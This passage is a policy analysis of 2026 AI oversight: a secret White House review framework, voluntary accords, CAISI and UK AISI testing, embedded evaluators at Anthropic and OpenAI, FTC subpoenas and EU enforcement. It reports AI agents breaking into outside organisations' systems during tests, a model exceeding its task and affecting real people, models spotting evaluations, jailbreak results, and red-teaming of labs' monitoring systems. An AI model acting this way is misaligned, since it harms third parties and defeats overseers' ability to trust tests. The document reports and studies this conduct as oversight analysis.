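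Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a political risk firm, describes them as vetted by the federal government. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, goes further, writing that officials had to approve each partner's access. Government emails that came to light in October support the stronger accounts, at least in outline, because officials used them to tell laboratories which partners they had cleared.

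On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The public had waited 12 days, a short delay that may have been useful, since a bank that gets a strong hacking model before criminals do can use it to find and fix its own weak points. But the order asks for time before trusted partners receive a model, and does not include the further delay that officials requested between the partners' access and the public release.

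Outsiders know much less about the releases that followed. The October records include messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners, dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners well after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Some of these messages may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which stayed limited to selected organisations after Commerce lifted its controls. The public description of the records doesn't include model names, and the records end before the releases of October and November.

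### The August framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

The next day, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. According to Gao, officials said they would give details only to the companies at the meeting. The text may not have been final even then, because participants discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. No single official was clearly in charge of the process, as the National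 Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

The most important detail to leak was that the framework covers only closed models. Officials told the companies that they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this decision. Executive Order 14409 makes no such distinction. The exemption looks odd on security grounds, since nobody can recall published weights, but there are practical arguments for it. Open models have trailed closed ones, so officials will usually have examined a closed model of similar ability first, and the developers of the best open models are in China and unlikely to volunteer. These arguments would offer little reassurance if an American company published a model that was ahead of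 the closed ones.

Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House for the standards by which it judged models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter in September asking for the framework's release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished that month, as did *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on 13 October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks among other things whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already lost access to Anthropic's models once because of the June export order.

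### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction. On the group's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

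In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, records of the legal authority for the system, and the terms on which AI companies join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group that month and then declined to produce the key documents.

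On 30 October, the group received a letter and a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small news site, the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would not release any part of them.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
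|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to laboratories about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

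According to the index, the whole framework is seven pages long, so it probably leaves a good deal to case-by-case judgement. The only record the government offered on the system's legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. This suggests that officials wrote no separate legal analysis of the finished framework, or at least none that the search found. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

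Some of the grounds for withholding are stronger than others. The names of trusted partners come from customer lists that the laboratories gave the government in confidence, and publishing them would show foreign hackers which organisations have early access to the most powerful tools. The claim about internal deliberations is strong for the May draft but weak for the framework, because courts have generally refused to let agencies use it for policies they have adopted and apply, and because the government had discussed the framework with more than ten companies. National security is the more serious obstacle to disclosure, because judges rarely overrule officials who say that a disclosure would cause "grave damage", and the government can share classified information with selected companies without giving up its secrecy.

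Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November. By then the lawsuit had produced a description of the framework's size, date and title, but none of its text.

### The accord of 29 September and the new name for AI

While the framework stayed secret, the White House reached a second, public arrangement with the industry. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some reports name its AI business, xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

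Officials use the framework to examine what an attacker could do with a model, while the accord is largely about what a model might do on its own. The accord's signatories promise controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By early August both OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

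The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
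- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different levels of protection. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, mentions no penalty for missing a date. Trump described enforcement as the companies "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

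Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures and sometimes have the knowledge to do it, as when Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. But a company can't easily see a competitor's internal controls, and one that complains loudly invites complaints about itself. Publicity probably enforces the accord better than mutual policing does, because journalists and customers can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. They can't check compliance with the framework because it is unpublished.

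The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump also ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his deputies on the task force is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

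The new name didn't change any thresholds or give any agency new powers, but it makes federal documents harder to read. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people at almost everything.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had set up involuntary preapproval under a voluntary label, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion, arguing that the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access to the models, and when the public can use them.

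Formally, a developer can refuse review without breaking a rule or owing a fine. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without a statute authorizing it, and that the order invokes none.

A developer cannot decline to be assessed, however. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA can assess any model, and that officials will tell the developer the result only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, complained that the benchmark is one "you can't see or contest". The practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because the NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have, so an unwilling developer would usually face designation only after launch. Under the order, designation alone also places no obligations on the developer.

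Developers that decline review still face a risk from other laws, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have. Commerce's letter to Anthropic therefore didn't breach the order's wording, although the Center for American Progress calls the letter and the order a "stark contradiction". Commerce could send such a developer a similar letter, as Jeffrey Kessler of BIS has hinted. A court might well strike down the letter, but the developer would lose its customers on the first day, months before the ruling. Few companies would risk that to launch a few weeks earlier.

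The evidence that officials punish refusal is weaker than critics suggest. Anthropic had not refused anything when Commerce restricted its models, and it had let officials test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. OpenAI did as officials asked. The June order shows that cooperation does not protect a developer, which is arguably worse for a company trying to plan than punishment for refusal would be.

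"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had a finished product and waited for permission to sell it. The term fits the whole system less well, because no law forbids release by default and developers of open-weight models face no review at all. An ordinary licensing law would also give applicants published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and usually a right of appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran to 60 days could not use the order to make officials stop. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

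The large developers disagree on what should replace it. Gao reports that OpenAI wants a federal law with one national safety standard. Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, even though Commerce shut the company down. Google proposes an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early limits on models themselves and defended open weights.

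### Secrecy, incumbents and the role of the NSA

Keeping the benchmark secret is meant to prevent developers from reading the test questions and training a model to do badly on them to avoid designation. It could also keep a foreign intelligence service from learning which kinds of attack the NSA worries about and which it has overlooked. Voluntary terms are easier to update than a law. Officials can revise a seven-page document in a week when a new model surprises them, whereas Congress might need years to amend a statute. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government doesn't need coercive power because leading laboratories already let CAISI test their models. It also argues that coercion would let officials hold up models to extract political concessions.

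These arguments don't justify withholding everything. A school can keep its exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the date and how to appeal a mark. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing whom a developer should contact, how long a review normally takes or what happens when officials and the developer disagree. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* lists both the classified threshold and the NSA director's final say over which models cross it as gaps in the order.

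The secrecy also favors large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A start-up building a security model can't plan for a review whose terms it has never seen, and its investors can't estimate the delay. Large laboratories bear most of the burden of review because they build most of the models that could qualify, but they can budget for it and have regular contact with the officials who run it.

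Customers face a similar divide. Because officials draw trusted partners from the laboratories' customer lists, a national bank that already buys from OpenAI has a much better chance of early access than a community bank that doesn't, even though the order names community banks among the institutions that need help. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could secretly accept one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without public criteria.

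The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal from October, focuses on the NSA's double role, in which the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed and, for example, misses a dangerous skill or counts a harmless one, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice.

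The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are nonprofit institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services after an outside assessment. The federation also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

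The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which pays several of the assessors and includes the NSA. They could catch a faulty test but would be poorly placed to resist a politically motivated decision, which many critics fear most after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Their work would also take up part of a window that lasts at most 30 days. Publishing the criteria would be less burdensome and would answer more of the objections. A water company could see whether it qualified, a rejected applicant could point to the rule it had met, and NIST could write the criteria without revealing anything about the benchmark.

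## Government testers and outside assessors inside the laboratories

Officials can examine a closed model only with help from its developer. At minimum, the developer can give testers an ordinary account, which lets them send requests and read the answers with every safeguard in place. It can also turn the safeguards off, so that testers see what the model could do for someone who got past them. Beyond that, it can share the reasoning the model writes before it answers, versions of the model saved during training, and logs of how its own employees use the model, and it can let testers question those employees. Deeper access reveals more about the risks, but also more of what the company wants to hide from competitors.

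### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and centred its mission on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on comparing American models with foreign ones. He also told it to guard against foreign regulation that burdens American companies. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift in federal policy generally, from questions such as whether a model's values match people's to protection from outside threats.

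CAISI has no power to require companies to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, agreeing to provide major new models before and after public release. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

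By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. That gives the government an advantage over any private tester, because it can check a model's answers about weapons against information that the developer's staff may not be allowed to see.

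The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service says that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore could not check CAISI's findings when Commerce and Anthropic both cited its work after the June export order.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, CAISI could test the models without permission and had no partner's secrets to protect.

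CAISI also writes voluntary guidance. In 2024, under its old name, it drafted advice for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models, and outside groups sent comments. This guidance could eventually matter more than individual tests, because a company without an agreement can still follow it once it is published.

Funding limits how much of this CAISI can do. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as benchmarks. For comparison, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

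Another difficulty is that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict a developer's exports by letter. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is therefore giving its export regulator evidence of the model's most dangerous abilities. Companies have cooperated anyway, perhaps because refusing looks riskier, but they have some reason to provide only what their agreements require.

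### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems and publishes far more about its cyber tests than CAISI does.

Many of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of computers that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows progress from one model to the next even when none of them finishes.

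Eight months later, on 1 December 2026, the institute published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range is a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

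The test had three important limitations. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had already acknowledged that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. A well-run bank would be a harder target than Zero Energy, but many hospitals and small companies also have nobody watching their networks at night.

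At $168 a run, cost would hardly deter a criminal group, so much depends on the safeguards that the institute switched off. The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI had given Astra that rating three months earlier. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The government test therefore confirmed what the developer had already announced, which is still valuable because a company might exaggerate its model's power to impress customers or understate it to avoid regulation.

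The institute can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the developer, as it did under Commerce's June order. A foreign government that tests American models needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's tolerance.

Testing a model without safeguards can itself cause harm. In a test it reported on 4 August 2026, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet connection on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. The institute and Anthropic both published further investigations in October. The episode is embarrassing for a safety institute,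 but it also revealed how the model behaves when a shortcut lies outside its instructions, which a score for hacking ability would not have shown.

### Why assessors want to work inside the companies

CAISI and the UK institute have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that such tests come too late. A company's own staff may use a model for months before its release, and the model could do damage in that time, for example by interfering with its successor's training. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face happened well before the stage at which outsiders usually test.

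Many risks also depend on the company more than on the model. An evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether the developer monitors all its internal uses or what its managers do after an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this awareness.

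Apollo Research would benefit from the change it proposes, since it wants to be one of the embedded evaluators, but its reasoning is sound. That reasoning applies less to the danger that mattered most in the June export order, that a customer would use a released model to attack someone. For that danger, the finished model and its safeguards are the right things to test.

### METR and Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work from outside for a year before it began working inside the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR described the review as relatively lightweight, and the review relied entirely on the internal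 version of the risk report.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion goes out of date as soon as the models improve, and Anthropic's strongest model on the report's cut-off date was already an internal one, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

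The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of Congress who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but a veto still distorts the public record because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks.

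The next arrangement did not include the veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei had promised this in September, and it also helps Anthropic meet its commitment under the White House accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

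METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

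The results of METR's first high-access assessment appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than outsiders expect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

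Readers can't easily check how METR reached its broader view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor, including those in China. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

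Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, which looks broader than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. The two METR publications also show a general tradeoff in which deeper access can improve an assessor's judgement but requires readers to take more of it on trust. When METR had little access, it could publish everything it wrote but had only the company's own report to rely on.

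Some critics don't trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from laboratories but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Part of its recent funding came through a programme whose funder depends mainly on investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

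METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge of bias. It criticised Anthropic's risk report while the company still held a veto, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator that wanted to please its host would probably not have published either. The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, who report to an agency that can punish it, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's only sanction is to tell the public.

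### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman similarly pledged employee-level access on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives the company time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

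NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot gives outside assessors much more restricted access than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

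The four organisations have different tasks:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. It can test versions of the model saved during the run, and it sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to.
- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether they try to do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in their reasoning.
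- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. It can use at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce.

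OpenAI reads the Transluce report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction is more damaging than the redactions, because outsiders have the fewest other sources of information about internal models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers far more often than the released one, it could warn OpenAI but not the public.

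The terms for Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bar the assessors from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells them unless the company formally confirms the statement or they establish it independently. This check has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence of its own staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its findings. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication or to redact confidential evidence, though it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

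The Transluce agreement includes an important safeguard that Anthropic's announced terms for METR do not clearly match. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. Assessors can therefore get alarming evidence to people with the power to act on it, though those people belong to the company's own foundation.

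It is too early to judge the pilots by their results, but an earlier exercise suggests they could find problems that insiders miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered new vulnerabilities.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

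The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can investigate AI companies without their consent. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

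The FTC's legal basis is its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that its agents stay within their instructions while its own records show that they often do not, the FTC might call that deceptive. If a company contests a demand, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. But the company cannot simply decline, as it could if CAISI asked, and an executive who lies under oath commits a crime.

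The FTC can therefore obtain records that an embedded assessor can't be sure of getting, such as the emails in which managers discussed an incident before they wrote the public account. It is much less able to discover things the company doesn't know. A subpoena for documents doesn't let officials run a model without its safeguards, and they would need technical help to interpret many of the records. Consumer protection is also an awkward basis for investigating a danger to people who are not customers, such as the owners of a network that an agent breaks into.

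Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The investigation may also make voluntary assessments less frank. An engineer who knows that the FTC could later demand her notes of a conversation with METR has a reason to be careful about what she says. But a company under investigation also has more to gain from an independent assessment that supports its account.

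### Consent, publication and power over a release

The arrangements differ most in what happens when the developer disagrees:

| | Who grants access | Unreleased models | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The developer, by agreement | Yes | CAISI, though the 2024 agreements promised no public results | Not CAISI; Commerce can threaten a licence requirement |
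| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | Yes | The institute | Not the institute |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Yes, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | The assessors, after possible redactions and delays | OpenAI, including its board's safety committee |
| FTC | The law, through subpoenas | Records about them, if relevant to the investigation | The FTC, usually only if it brings a case | A court, if the FTC proves a violation |

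The bodies with the deepest technical access cannot compel developers to do anything. Only one body can compel answers, and it cannot test the models. An assessor that finds something alarming has to persuade the developer, and then perhaps the public, and the developer may stop it from showing its evidence. Persuasion may be enough when the company values its reputation and the problem is easy to fix, but it is weak protection when a fix would make the company lose its lead over a competitor.

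A government could learn more from these private assessments without running its own tests. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers, but officials don't build rival models and already handle trade secrets from many industries. If METR and Transluce sent CAISI the unredacted reports they give the companies, officials would probably learn far more about internal models than they could from their own tests. The published terms do not provide for this. Developers would have good reason to resist. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would attract hackers, and Commerce could use a frank report to justify another export order.

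A law could ease part of that fear by limiting what officials may do with the reports, and it could also stop a company from ending an assessment because it dislikes the findings. Neither protection is possible while access depends on the developer's consent. The European Union, California and New York have started to replace some of that consent with legal duties to report.

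## Binding duties on developers in the European Union, California and New York

Anthropic must comply with the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whereas it can choose to end METR's stay in its offices. New York's RAISE Act will also bind it from 1 January 2027. These laws require developers to assess the dangers of their frontier models, put their safety procedures in writing and report serious incidents, and they let governments seek fines from developers that don't. None of the laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model.

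### The EU rules on general-purpose models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models whatever people use them for. The duties in that chapter began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

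Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm to health, security or society across the EU.

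The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Diffusion Rule. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would cross that line:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable or widely used. Because either side can contest the result, using compute as a crude measure does less harm here than it would in a rule based on compute alone.

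The provider of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires developers who sign the code to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, and must normally use outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

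Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way to the AI Office that it complies, which could be harder without an agreed checklist.

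### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU had postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the start of enforcement against model providers.

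The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and businesses that build on the models.

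A harder case arose in the summer, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during testing and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

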